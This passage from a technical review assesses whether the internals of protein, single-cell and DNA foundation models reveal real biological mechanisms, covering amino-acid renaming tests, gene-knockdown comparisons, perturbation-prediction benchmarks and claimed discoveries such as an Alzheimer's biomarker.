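The contact score depends on the block's size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which stays the same when the entries are reordered.

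After renaming, the protein models stopped predicting nearly all of their original top contacts. The table gives the share that each model still predicted.

| Model | Two letters swapped | All 20 letters renamed at random | Renamed only within similar groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 0.702 | 0.015 | 0.655 |
| MSA Transformer | 0.775 | 0.147 | 0.536 |
| AMPLIFY | 0.559 | 0.056 | 0.414 |
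| Potts model (inverse covariance) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last column covers swaps between chemically similar amino acids, such as lysine and arginine, which affect 15 of the 20. The models were run on different sets of proteins, so comparisons between rows are rough. Larger ESM-2 models did no better with random renaming, keeping 0.042 of their contacts at 8 million parameters and 0.035 at 3 billion. In the protein ubiquitin, the 650-million-parameter model's precision fell from 0.737 to 0.053, while the Potts model's stayed at 0.316.

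The number of changed positions does not explain the collapse. In cytochrome c, renaming amino acids within groups of similar ones changed 76 of 104 positions and preserved 70 per cent of ESM-2's contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved about 1 per cent. In protein G, however, renaming within groups preserved only 7 per cent.

One objection is that the comparison with ESM-2 is uneven, because the Potts model is refitted to the renamed family and ESM-2 is not. ESM-2 receives a single sequence, which contains no covariation, so any information it uses about coevolution must already be in its weights, encoded in the original letters. The MSA Transformer result partly answers this objection, because that model receives the whole renamed alignment and could in principle infer the dependencies from it. It still lost most of its contacts, although 0.147 is well above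 the roughly 0.02 expected by chance, so it may make some use of the column statistics.

Batra and Keluskar also consider whether the contacts disappear just because the renamed proteins are too unfamiliar to ESM-2. They point out that the model's likelihood stops falling once about six letters have moved, while the contacts keep disappearing. This doesn't settle the question, because a likelihood near its floor has little room to fall even if the proteins become more unfamiliar. The swaps within groups are better evidence against this explanation, because they produced proteins unlike anything in nature and the contacts mostly survived.

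The best defense of models that fail this test is that swapping amino acids changes a protein's chemistry. A protein with tryptophan in place of every lysine would probably not fold into the old shape, so even a model that understood chemistry perfectly would fail to predict the old contacts. A model can therefore fail without relying on a shallow shortcut. Still, the failure means that high contact accuracy does not show that the model runs the classical calculation on whatever letters it receives. The results fit better with stored knowledge of which particular amino acids go together, in line with the earlier finding that ESM-2 stores patterns for pairs of interacting fragments.

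The promoter test and the renaming test both change a model's input and examine its output or a contact map, so they don't show which heads or features are responsible for a success or failure. Simulated cells could help show this for single-cell models. Researchers could train a small scGPT on cells simulated from a known network, with enough perturbed cells to determine the network's links. They could then confirm that the model's predictions depend on those links, and use feature ablation and circuit tracing to check whether the traced edges match them. Nobody appears to have tested the Geneformer tracing method this way.

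## Comparing model internals with gene-knockdown experiments

Nobody knows the full regulatory network of a real cell, but a knockdown screen records what happened when an experimenter reduced one gene's expression. Kendiukhov used the Replogle screen to check the sparse features and traced circuits in single-cell models.

### Features that change after a knockdown

The feature test covered 100 genes knocked down in K562 cells, 48 of them transcription factors with targets in TRRUST. Kendiukhov ran 20 cells from each knockdown through Geneformer, encoded the layer-11 activations as features, and compared the feature strengths with those in control cells. A feature counted as responding if the difference was statistically significant and had an effect size above 0.5. Kendiukhov then tested whether the features responding to each transcription factor's knockdown were enriched for that factor's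 known targets.

Ninety-two of the 100 knockdowns changed at least one feature. For only 3 of the 48 factors (6.2 per cent) did the knockdown change features tied to the factor's known targets, far below the 30 per cent that Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. Kendiukhov interprets this to mean that Geneformer encodes a shift in the cell's state but not which genes the factor regulates.

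The figure of 92 is weak evidence of what Geneformer has learned. The knockdown had already changed the cells' gene expression in the laboratory, and that changed expression was part of the model's input. Almost any function of the input would change as a result. Comparing two groups of 20 control cells would show how many features differ without a knockdown.

The same fact makes the 3 out of 48 result harder to interpret. Geneformer's features only had to reflect a response already present in the data, not predict it. If a factor's targets barely changed in those 20 cells, no feature could have tracked them. Running the enrichment test on the raw expression data would check for this. If the genes that changed match the TRRUST targets for only a few factors, the low count comes from limits in the data and the database and can't be used to judge the model.

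The test also had few features to match. The average knockdown changed only 2.54 of about 4,600 features, and a factor could pass only if one of the changed features matched its short TRRUST list. The Geneformer atlas has 2,222 TRRUST matches over 18 layers, about 123 per layer, so for many factors layer 11 may contain no feature that could have passed. But if each factor had a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, two or three of the 48 would pass. The result is compatible with no regulatory signal and also with a fair amount of signal that the test could not detect.

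### Is the model the bottleneck?

Kendiukhov tested one alternative explanation, that autoencoders trained only on K562 cells might lack features for regulation in other tissues. He trained new autoencoders half on K562 activations and half on activations from healthy immune, kidney and lung cells. They did slightly better in layer 11, where 5 of the 48 factors passed. Four passed in layer 5, one in layer 17 and none in layer 0. Because the gain was so small, Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer's own representations are the bottleneck.

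That goes too far, because the control changed only the dictionary's training data. The type of autoencoder, the number of active features, the 20 cells per knockdown and the reliance on TRRUST all stayed the same, and any of them could be the bottleneck instead. Kendiukhov lists TRRUST's gaps and the single dictionary design among the study's limitations, but the conclusion does not take them into account.

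No factor passed with both dictionaries. MAX, PHB2 and SRF passed only with the K562 dictionary, while ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB passed only with the multi-tissue one. Kendiukhov takes this as a sign that the improvement was unsystematic, but it casts just as much doubt on the original three results.

### The sign of a response

Traced circuits allow a different comparison, because each edge has a direction and a sign. To turn edges into predictions about genes, Kendiukhov took the 15 genes that most strongly activate each feature and paired each of the source feature's genes with each of the target feature's genes. One edge can produce 225 gene pairs, all with the same sign. A negative edge means that removing the source feature weakens the target feature, so the prediction is that knocking down the source gene lowers the target gene's expression.

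In the March 2026 preprint, Kendiukhov reported that the predicted direction was right for 56.4 per cent of 282,250 pairs in K562, "marginally above the 50% chance level". But 50 per cent is chance only if at least one of the two sets of signs is evenly balanced, and neither is. About 85 per cent of the predictions are negative, and so are more than half of the measured changes. If the two sets of signs have nothing to do with each other, they still agree with probability

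$$P(\text{pred}<0)\,P(\text{obs}<0) + P(\text{pred}>0)\,P(\text{obs}>0)$$

With 85 per cent of the predictions and 55 per cent of the observations negative, assigning the predicted signs at random would give the right answer 53.5 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.535). The journal version therefore gives this baseline beside each accuracy figure and focuses on how far accuracy exceeds it.

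| Cells | Gene pairs | Number | Right direction | Expected from signs alone | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | All | 785,087 | 52.08% | 52.06% | 0.03 |
| RPE1 | All | 816,410 | 56.40% | 56.05% | 0.35 |
| K562 | Bound in ChIP-seq | 3,545 | 56.05% | 55.16% | 0.89 |
| RPE1 | Bound in ChIP-seq | 5,009 | 60.27% | 59.24% | 1.03 |

The first row does not subtract exactly because of rounding. The preprint's 56.4 per cent was for K562 and is a different result from the 56.40 per cent for RPE1 here. In the journal version, accuracy for K562 fell to 52.08 per cent, presumably because the set of pairs had nearly tripled, and the correction then removed practically all of the remaining excess over 50 per cent.

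The 816,410 pairs are not independent, because they come from only 339 source genes and many share a single edge. The excess of 0.35 points is therefore much more uncertain than it would be with independent pairs, where it would be highly significant. In both cell lines, the strength of an edge also has essentially no correlation with the size of the measured response.

### Targets that the factor binds

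A knockdown also affects genes that the targeted factor does not regulate directly, and these effects might hide a signal from the direct targets. Kendiukhov therefore separated out the pairs in which ChIP-seq shows the source gene's protein binding near the target gene. For these pairs, the excess rises to 0.89 points in K562 and 1.03 in RPE1, which is 10 to 30 times the excess for indirect pairs, according to the paper's abstract.

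The paper's figures give a ratio of about 30 in K562 and 3 in RPE1. The ratio of 30 has a denominator of only 0.03 points, so a tiny change in the indirect pairs would alter it greatly. Neither excess is clearly different from zero, because the standard error is about 0.8 points with 3,545 pairs and 0.7 with 5,009, even if every pair is treated as independent. Among bound pairs, stronger edges also went with slightly smaller measured responses (correlations of −0.12 and −0.17), so a biologist choosing experiments by edge strength would do slightly worse than by choosing at random. A possible explanation, which Kendiukhov suggests, is that cells buffer their core targets against disturbance.

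The circuits appear to agree better with the binding data alone. Pairs of transcription factors and targets predicted from the K562 circuits appear in ENCODE's ChIP-seq data 2.06 times as often as expected by chance, compared with 1.12 times for TRRUST. Kendiukhov prefers the ChIP-seq comparison because much of that data comes from K562 cells, whereas TRRUST merges results from many tissues.

Since 37.5 per cent of all possible pairs appear in the ChIP-seq data, an enrichment of 2.06 means that about 77 per cent of the predicted pairs do. But the possible pairs include every gene in the collection, including many that are inactive in K562 cells. Transcription factors bind mostly near active genes, and Geneformer receives only genes detected in the cell. If the same factors were paired at random with active K562 genes, more than 37.5 per cent of those pairs would also appear in the data, but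 it is not clear how many more. Until someone makes that comparison, the enrichment of 2.06 is weak evidence that the circuits identify the right targets for a given factor.

Kendiukhov also tried primary human T cells, which avoid the objection that K562 and RPE1 are abnormal cell lines. The direction was right for 50.35 per cent of 1,557 pairs, against 50.68 per cent expected. (Kendiukhov gives the excess as −0.03 points, but the difference between those figures is −0.33.) This null result is very weak evidence, because only one of the 20 genes knocked out in that screen was among the genes behind the layer-0 source features. The screen also used full CRISPR knockouts, which disable a gene while leaving its RNA level nearly unchanged, so it is a poor match for a method based on RNA levels.

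### Asking the whole model instead

Feature and circuit tests can fail because the interpretability method misses something the model has learned. Benchmarking the model's predictions avoids that problem. The researcher holds out some knockdowns, uses the model to predict how gene expression will change, and compares the predictions with measurements from the cells.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models, including Geneformer and scGPT, and two other deep networks. In one task, they trained the models on the effects of activating 100 single genes and 62 pairs, then tested their predictions for 62 new pairs. All the models had clearly larger errors than a baseline that added the two single-gene effects. For most genes, scGPT's predictions hardly varied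 across perturbations.

For single genes that the models had never seen perturbed, none of the deep networks in the test consistently beat a prediction of the average training response, or a linear model of the form

$$Y \approx G\,W\,P^{T} + b$$

Here $Y$ holds the expression of each gene under each perturbation, and $b$ is each gene's average. $G$ describes each measured gene with ten numbers, $P$ does the same for each perturbed gene, and the regression fits only $W$. This form can test a foundation model's embeddings separately from the model's own prediction method. With scGPT's gene embeddings as $G$, the linear model did at least as well as scGPT and beat the average response, but it did not consistently beat the same linear model with embeddings computed from the training data. The linear model did best when $P$ came from knockdowns in another cell line. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues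 conclude that embeddings pretrained on cell atlases were only slightly better than random ones, while pretraining on perturbation data did help.

Other groups found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports a simple baseline that outperforms the best deep networks. In *Systema*, predicting the average perturbed cell worked about as well as using scGPT on data from ten screens.

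### The dispute over metrics

Developers replied that the benchmarks reward the wrong thing. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by scGPT's Bo Wang, attributes the average response's success as a prediction to shifts that all perturbed cells share relative to controls. Suppose that nearly every knockdown changes four genes by (2, 2, 0, 0), and that one knockdown also raises the third gene, giving (2, 2, 1, 0). A prediction of (2, 2, 0, 0) contains no information specific to that knockdown, yet its correlation with the actual response is 0.90. The same problem made variance such a good predictor in the attention tests, where some genes responded to almost any knockdown.

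*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* tests whether 13 metrics can separate good predictions from uninformative ones on 14 datasets, and finds that mean squared error and the usual correlation often cannot. On metrics that can, such as weighted errors and rankings, deep networks beat both the linear models and a baseline that predicts the average response. This is a fair criticism of the earlier benchmarks, but it doesn't show how the networks make better predictions, since a model needs to learn much less than a regulatory network to beat an uninformative baseline.

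*Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful contribution from a model developer. It comes from GenBio AI, which makes AIDO.Cell, and compares more than 600 models, mainly on about 2,000 knockdowns in each of four cell lines. Its standard method predicts the effect of an unseen knockdown by averaging the responses to knockdowns of the training genes with the most similar embeddings. The method is deliberately simple, so differences in accuracy mostly reflect the embeddings.

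The ten best embeddings all came from prior knowledge, such as STRING's networks, functional annotations and written descriptions of genes. On K562, the best one closed 77 per cent of the gap between the average training response and the estimated limit set by experimental error. Among models trained on expression data, scGPT and AIDO.Cell clearly beat a principal component analysis of the control cells, but Geneformer ranked near the average training response, so these results don't support a single conclusion about foundation models. The comparison with principal components is not quite even, because scGPT trained on millions of cells from many tissues, while the components came only from the screen's control cells.

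Evaluation is still unreliable in late 2026. Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* that a common procedure copies a model's single predicted profile to match the number of real cells, then runs a significance test as if the copies were separate cells. They calculated that comparing 100 copies with 100 control cells inflates the test statistic about 7.6-fold. Two thirds of all predicted changes came out as significant, including some tiny ones. Taking this into account, they compared eight methods on six knockdown datasets. A random forest (a collection of decision trees) using Gene Ontology features did best, followed by a random forest using embeddings from the foundation model scFoundation. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

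### Models trained on knockdowns

If a model learns little about interventions from ordinary cell data, the natural remedy is to train it on data from interventions. The model in *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* is trained this way, but it performed worse than both random forests in the comparison by Panagopoulos and colleagues.

STATE, the predictor that Rezaei Jafari's team tested on simulated cells, combines a foundation model that encodes control cells with a decoder that learns from perturbation screens. In *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the decoder with three different encoders on knockdowns in four cell lines. They then compared each version with a ridge regression, a simple linear method, that used the same inputs as the decoder. The scores are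 correlations between predicted and measured changes, and "far" means that the true response is unlike any in the training data for that cell line.

| Predictor | All held-out knockdowns | Far from training |
|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| Decoder with SE-600M | 0.374 | 0.093 |
| Ridge regression, same inputs | 0.377 | 0.148 |
| Decoder with Tahoe-x1 | 0.438 | 0.140 |
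| Ridge regression, same inputs | 0.398 | 0.159 |
| Decoder with scGPT | 0.337 | 0.071 |
| Ridge regression, same inputs | 0.367 | 0.140 |

All three versions accurately predict the effects of knocking down RPL6, a ribosomal gene, because knocking down other ribosomal genes in the training data produces similar responses. No other gene in the training data produces a response like SNAPC5's, and all three versions predict that knockdown badly, even though the decoder also trains on every knockdown in the other three cell lines.

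Interventions inside the decoder help explain the pattern. For a given knockdown, the first attention layer adds a vector with almost the same direction to every control cell, and only its length varies. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues kept just this shared direction, accuracy with SE-600M and Tahoe-x1 fell by no more than 0.003. Replacing it with a random direction eliminated all of the accuracy with SE-600M and more than half with Tahoe-x1. With scGPT, keeping only the shared direction lowered accuracy from 0.337 to 0.265, so the explanation fits that version less well. Across knockdowns, these vectors lie within 4 to 32 directions that can be estimated from the training data, and the decoder incorrectly predicts responses that require other directions.

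Laboratories can also use this work to decide which predictions to trust before running an experiment, by measuring the distance between each prediction and the nearest training response. The correlation between that distance and accuracy averages 0.81 in absolute value. This is one of the few cases so far in which studying a single-cell model's internals has produced a testable claim about knockdown data, though the claim explains the model's failures rather than the cell's behavior.

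### Absent, or not extracted?

The poor match between model internals and knockdowns has two possible explanations. The models may never have learned directed regulation. Their training rewards the use of any gene that helps predict another, whether it is a cause, an effect or neither, and in the simulated network of 128 genes, the statistics of unperturbed cells were not enough to determine the links. Alternatively, the models may have learned some directed regulation that attention maps, TopK features and single ablations fail to recover.

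If the model hasn't learned which genes regulate which, better dictionaries and probes will keep finding groups of related genes without showing how they regulate each other. Perturbation data will also help about as much whether or not the model was first trained on a cell atlas. If the model has learned this but current methods fail to extract it, a better method should match the knockdown results more closely without any change to the weights, and a pretrained model should need data from fewer knockdowns than an untrained copy to reach the same accuracy.

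Cole and colleagues have the best evidence for failed extraction. They fine-tuned a small AIDO.Cell model by simulating the knockout in its input, and it predicted the effects of K562 knockdowns better than either of two methods that used its frozen embeddings. The same model did worse than the frozen embeddings when it was fine-tuned another way, so the extraction method matters. Fine-tuning an untrained copy of AIDO.Cell with the same simulated knockouts would show how much of the gain came from pretraining.

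But good predictions don't require information about which genes regulate which. Someone who knows only that RPL6 belongs with the other ribosomal genes can predict the effects of its knockdown well, and the Gene Ontology features that performed best in the comparison by Panagopoulos and colleagues mostly record that kind of membership. Single-cell models do seem to learn which genes belong together, and simple methods can retrieve this information. They plausibly don't learn directed regulatory links, but this is unproven because the tests that found none would probably have missed a modest signal. Knockdowns like SNAPC5's could provide better evidence, because similarity to known responses doesn't help predict them. If a pretrained model beat its untrained copy on such genes, especially on the targets that a factor binds directly, the result would be hard to explain unless the model had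 learned directed links.

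## Biological findings drawn from model internals

Some researchers extract a structure from a model and present it as a biological finding or a useful method. These claims vary widely in strength. Recovery of known biology means the model contains something biologists had already established. A better tool does a known job better than existing software, even if it reveals nothing new about cells. A new hypothesis is a biological claim nobody had made before, and a confirmed new mechanism is one that has also held up in an experiment on cells or molecules.

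| Finding | What was new | Outside check | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial family tree in Evo 2 | Nothing about bacteria | Held-out branches of the published tree | Recovery of known biology |
| Blood-development algorithm from scGPT | The algorithm | Cells from other datasets | Possibly a better tool, on some tasks |
| Virus-related feature in Evo 2 | Some unannotated regions | 80 bacterial genomes | Recovery of known biology |
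| Missing motif and domain labels from ESM-2 | Entries missing from one database | A second database | Recovery of known biology |
| Sugar-binding sites from ESM-2 | The sites' locations | None | New hypothesis |
| DNA fragment length in Alzheimer's disease | The link to the disease | 25 people | New hypothesis |
| Heart genes chosen with Geneformer | A role for TEAD4 | Knockouts in heart tissue | New hypothesis with laboratory support |

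Nobody appears to have published a laboratory experiment that confirms a new mechanism first found in a model's features or circuits, so no case reaches the highest grade. The gene pairs that Kendiukhov derived from traced circuits would count as hypotheses, but their predicted directions were correct only slightly more often than chance.

### The tree of life in Evo 2

A DNA model can predict the next letter better if it recognises what kind of organism the sequence comes from. In *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*, the interpretability company Goodfire looked for this information inside Evo 2. It took random stretches of 4,000 letters from more than 2,400 bacterial species and averaged the layer-24 vectors for each species. Random sampling matters because two versions of the same gene would have similar vectors anyway. For comparison, Goodfire used evolutionary distances from a public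 database, which calculates them from mutations in 120 shared genes.

The team then trained a linear map $W$ from each species' average vector $x$ to a point $z$ in ten dimensions, so that the angle between two points would match the distance between the species:

$$z = W(x - b), \qquad \hat{d}_{12} = \beta \arccos\big(\cos(z_1, z_2)\big)$$

In two dimensions, for example, the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, or 0.785 radians. If $\beta$ is 2, the predicted distance is 1.57.

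The predicted distances had a correlation of 0.98 with the true ones in training and about 0.9 for whole branches of the tree that the team had held out. The held-out result is good evidence that the map works for unfamiliar groups, but it doesn't show that Evo 2 represents ancestry. Goodfire's own follow-up suggests a simpler explanation, because the frequencies of DNA sequences of up to four letters in each genome predicted the species' positions in the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9.

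Biologists already knew that related bacteria have similar DNA letter frequencies. Suppose G and C make up 40, 41 and 65 per cent of the letters in three species. A model that adjusts its predictions to this composition will place the first two species close together without any information about their ancestry. Training the same map directly on letter frequencies would show how much Evo 2 adds. Goodfire didn't alter the ten dimensions and check whether Evo 2's predictions changed, so the result doesn't show that the model uses them.

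### An algorithm for blood-cell development

Blood cells develop from stem cells through a branching series of stages. In *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, Kendiukhov (2026) adapted Goodfire's method to look for this series in scGPT, then turned the result into software that runs without the model.

The software starts from matrices exported from scGPT's attention heads, each covering 1,200 genes by 1,200 genes. Kendiukhov describes them as value-projection weights, but such a projection in scGPT turns 512 numbers into 64, so a gene-by-gene matrix must include something else, perhaps the gene embeddings. The software multiplies a cell's expression profile by differences between the average matrices of early, middle and late layers. A small trained adaptor reduces the result to ten numbers, and a simple readout uses these to classify the cell or estimate its maturity.

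The main test ordered each donor's cells by maturity. The software's ordering had an average absolute rank correlation of 0.439 with the known stages, compared with 0.331 for Palantir, a standard tool for this task. Kendiukhov used absolute values because an ordering can come out backwards. The software also separated CD4 from CD8 T cells slightly better than the other tools, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.849 for the best of them. Raw expression was better at identifying developmental stages and at recovering the branches without labels. The ten-number representation also worked on immune cells from seven other cohorts but failed on a small lung dataset.

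Kendiukhov calls the algorithm extracted from scGPT the first competitive, biologically useful one obtained from a foundation model through mechanistic interpretability. However, much of its advantage seems to come from how Kendiukhov trained the adaptor. The adaptor was trained to reproduce the number of developmental steps between cell types, and the winning version was also trained on stage labels. Palantir received neither, although the test scored both methods on agreement with the known developmental stages. With the same scGPT matrices but an adaptor trained on group averages instead of single cells, the correlation was only 0.235, lower than for every outside method.

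The algebra points the same way, because every step up to the ten numbers is linear. In a compact version that uses one head's matrix $A$, with adaptor weights $W$ and a constant $c$, the ten numbers are

$$z = (xA)W - c = x(AW) - c$$

An adaptor trained directly on the expression profile $x$ could learn the product $AW$. The scGPT matrix may still make a good solution easier to find from limited data. To measure this benefit, Kendiukhov would have to train the same adaptor on raw expression, and again with a random matrix in place of $A$, but the benchmark includes neither comparison. It does include small networks trained to classify cells from raw expression. These networks were better than the extracted software at identifying stages and worse at identifying T-cell subtypes, but the benchmark doesn't report how well they ordered cells by maturity.

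Kendiukhov also describes the signal as "surprisingly localized" in head 5 of layer 2. But when Kendiukhov refitted the adaptor for each of the five leading heads, which are in layers 0, 2 and 6, their correlations with developmental distance ranged only from 0.610 to 0.636, and a head in layer 0 had the highest by a small margin. Such similar results would be expected if many different matrices worked about equally well.

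### Features that point to missing annotations

Sparse features can also reveal gaps in databases. If a feature is active on nearly every protein with a certain label and also on one without it, that protein may be missing the label. Simon and Zou found a feature in ESM-2 for the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. One protein strongly activated the feature but had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. A second feature revealed a missing label for a protein-cutting domain in the same way. Both are useful corrections to Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, already had the information.

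A third feature activates next to the sites where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou used it, together with the known sites in one enzyme, to propose binding sites in related enzymes where none were labeled. They note that the proposals still need validation. A laboratory could mutate the proposed amino acids and measure whether the enzyme still binds the sugar compound.

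The best-known example from DNA involves prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial ones. In the preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26 of Evo 2 and found a feature that activates on known prophages in *E. coli*. The feature also activates in regions that contain genes typical of prophages but that the detection program geNomad had not marked as viral.

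The same feature activates on CRISPR spacers, pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store after an infection, and it stayed active when Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers' letters. They conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses instead of having memorised viral sequences. That is reasonable, but because the scrambled letters have no viral origin, the result also means that the feature can respond to a sequence's surroundings.

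*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The feature had a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. A classifier trained on Evo 2's embeddings scored 0.680, and geNomad, an existing tool, scored about 0.79. The feature's score is impressive for a single feature, but its activity was clean in some genomes and noisy in others.

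In the same study, Lindsey and colleagues manually reviewed 305 regions that at least two DNA models had flagged outside the known annotations. These regions came from whole-genome scans, not from the feature. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and 92 to be possible ones. The other 191 had only a weak signal, looked like other kinds of mobile DNA, or were unlikely to be viral. A few striking examples of unannotated prophages are therefore weak evidence that such predictions are reliable.

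Written descriptions of features need the same kind of check. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a language model's description can sound coherent but be false. For example, it may name a motif at one end of a protein when the feature also activates at the other end. The paper's method therefore turns each label into a falsifiable prediction.

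### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The strongest candidate for a new hypothesis found through sparse features concerns DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that Prima Mente trained on DNA sequences and the chemical marks attached to them. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from blood samples. Nine sparse features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected the classifier to rely on the chemical marks, which earlier studies had linked to the disease.

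Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. The team calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 genome regions, kept the 11 most consistent of these 2,478 candidates, and fitted a logistic regression to data from 81 people. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.78 on 25 people from a separate cohort, compared with 0.55 for a similar model based on the chemical marks.

Building a simple model from the proposed signal and testing it on new patients is a good way to check an interpretation, but 25 people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95 per cent interval for fragment length (0.56 to 0.95) overlaps heavily with the interval for chemical marks (0.29 to 0.79). Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may track the disease or merely correlate with a confounder, and that establishing a mechanism would take experiments. The company's *Life Sciences* page describes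 the result less cautiously, as "the first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model.

Interpretability helped researchers pick out one signal among the many they could have tried. The finding is still only a possible marker of disease, and it doesn't explain why the fragments would differ in people with Alzheimer's.

### Testing Geneformer's choices in heart tissue

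The laboratory evidence is better for Geneformer, but it comes from in silico deletion rather than from features or circuits. Theodoris and colleagues used in silico deletion to identify the gene TEAD4, and knocking out TEAD4 weakened heart tissue.

They also used the method to look for treatments for cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. They fine-tuned Geneformer to distinguish healthy from diseased heart cells, then searched for genes whose deletion moved the diseased cells' embeddings towards the healthy ones. They separately knocked out two of these genes, GSN and PLN, in heart tissue with a mutation in TTN, a common genetic cause of the disease, and the tissue contracted more strongly.

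These experiments tested predictions on living tissue, which none of the feature studies above did. PLN was an unsurprising candidate because its protein restrains the heart's contraction and researchers had long studied it as a treatment target. The experiments also covered so few genes that it is hard to tell how often Geneformer's predictions are right. Knocking out the top genes from a simpler ranking, such as one based on how much expression differs between healthy and diseased hearts, would show whether Geneformer's predictions are better.

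As with TEAD4, the knockouts show that the genes matter to this tissue, but they don't show which molecular events are involved or how Geneformer selected the genes. A model can be useful for choosing experiments even if nobody understands how it selects candidates.

### Selection and calibration

Published findings are a selected sample. An automated search for the blood-development study rejected dozens of hypotheses before one passed all the thresholds. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that success, because one threshold was a p-value of 0.001. Fifty independent false hypotheses would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

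Selection is a bigger concern for a second structure, which describes signalling between cells and which Kendiukhov presents as evidence that the extraction method generalises. At first, it did worse than two principal components on an external dataset. Kendiukhov revised the method several times, and its margin over that baseline rose from −0.091 to +0.006. None of the versions trained on the external data, but repeatedly checking against the same dataset can still favour changes that happen to suit it, so a margin this small needs to be confirmed on a new dataset.

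Hand-picked examples also make it hard to judge how often a feature is right. For the Nudix box, Simon and Zou report that every other protein that strongly activated the feature already had the label, but they give no comparable figure for the other two features. It is therefore unclear how often an unlabelled protein that activates those features has the domain or site. Reviewing every candidate, as Lindsey and colleagues did, gives a much better idea of what a laboratory would find if it tested the next candidate.

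Defenders of this work can reply that a method should recover known biology, such as the bacterial family tree, before anyone trusts it to find something unknown. This is a good reason to publish recoveries, as long as researchers also measure how often the method is wrong. For evolutionary distances, they can measure this by testing the method on held-out branches of the tree. But an error rate measured on one dataset may not apply to another, even for the same task. When Lindsey and colleagues moved from balanced test sets to whole genomes, false-positive rates rose twofold to tenfold.

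Calibration can also show that a model lacks the mechanism researchers hoped to find. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites experiments in which models predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's laws. It argues that interpretability means "interpreting the model, not the world", and that researchers should build explanatory structure into training instead of hoping to extract it afterwards. The Alzheimer's case suggests that extraction can still produce hypotheses worth testing, even when the model has learned only a correlation.

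## What would have to be true for a model's internals to reveal a cell's mechanism

An argument that runs from a circuit in Geneformer to a regulatory link in a cell depends on five conditions, and it fails if any one of them is false:

1. The training data determine the mechanism, so that no rival mechanism would have produced the same data.
2. Training makes the model learn that mechanism, and not just something else that predicts equally well.
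3. The interpretability method finds what the model learned.
4. The resulting description is faithful to the computation, so it correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the model's internal state.
5. The parts of the description correspond to parts of the cell.

Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing another. For example, the methionine circuit in ESM2 is a largely faithful account of the model's computation, but no part of it corresponds to the ribosome.

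### Do the data determine the mechanism?

Take two genes, A and B. Measure each as a difference from its average, scale it to a variance of 1, and suppose that the correlation between them across ordinary cells is 0.8. If A drives B, a simple model is

$$B = 0.8A + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{Var}(\varepsilon) = 0.36$$

If B drives A, then A and B swap places in the model. With normally distributed noise, both models produce the same data, and so does a model in which an unmeasured gene drives both A and B. The three models differ only in what happens when an experimenter sets a gene's level.

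| True wiring | Average B where A happens to be −2 | Average B after forcing A to −2 | Average A after forcing B to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives B | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
| B drives A | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| An unmeasured gene drives both | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |

Masked training on unperturbed cells trains a model only on predictions like those in the "happens to be" column, so the model can get all of them right without any information about the other two columns.

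The direction of the link is not identifiable from these data. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the effects of interventions. If we assume the noise isn't normally distributed, its shape can sometimes reveal the direction, but the usual methods for this also assume that no hidden gene drives both genes.

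### What breaks the tie

Interventions are the most direct solution, because knocking down A and then B distinguishes all three rows of the table. CRISPRi lowers a gene's expression without fixing it at a set level, but that is enough here. Lowering A's average by 2 lowers B's by 1.6 if A drives B, and otherwise leaves B unchanged. *Causal machine learning for single-cell genomics* (Tejada-Lapuerta, Bertin and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in practice, CRISPR knockouts can have off-target effects or fail to edit the genome at all.

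*Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies* shows that perturbing too few genes also limits how many links any algorithm can infer. Even when the links are known, expression data may not reveal whether a transcription factor activates or represses its targets. *Inferring the role of transcription factors in regulatory networks* takes the *E. coli* network as given and proves that expression profiles can settle this for at most 40.8 per cent of the network, even when they cover every gene.

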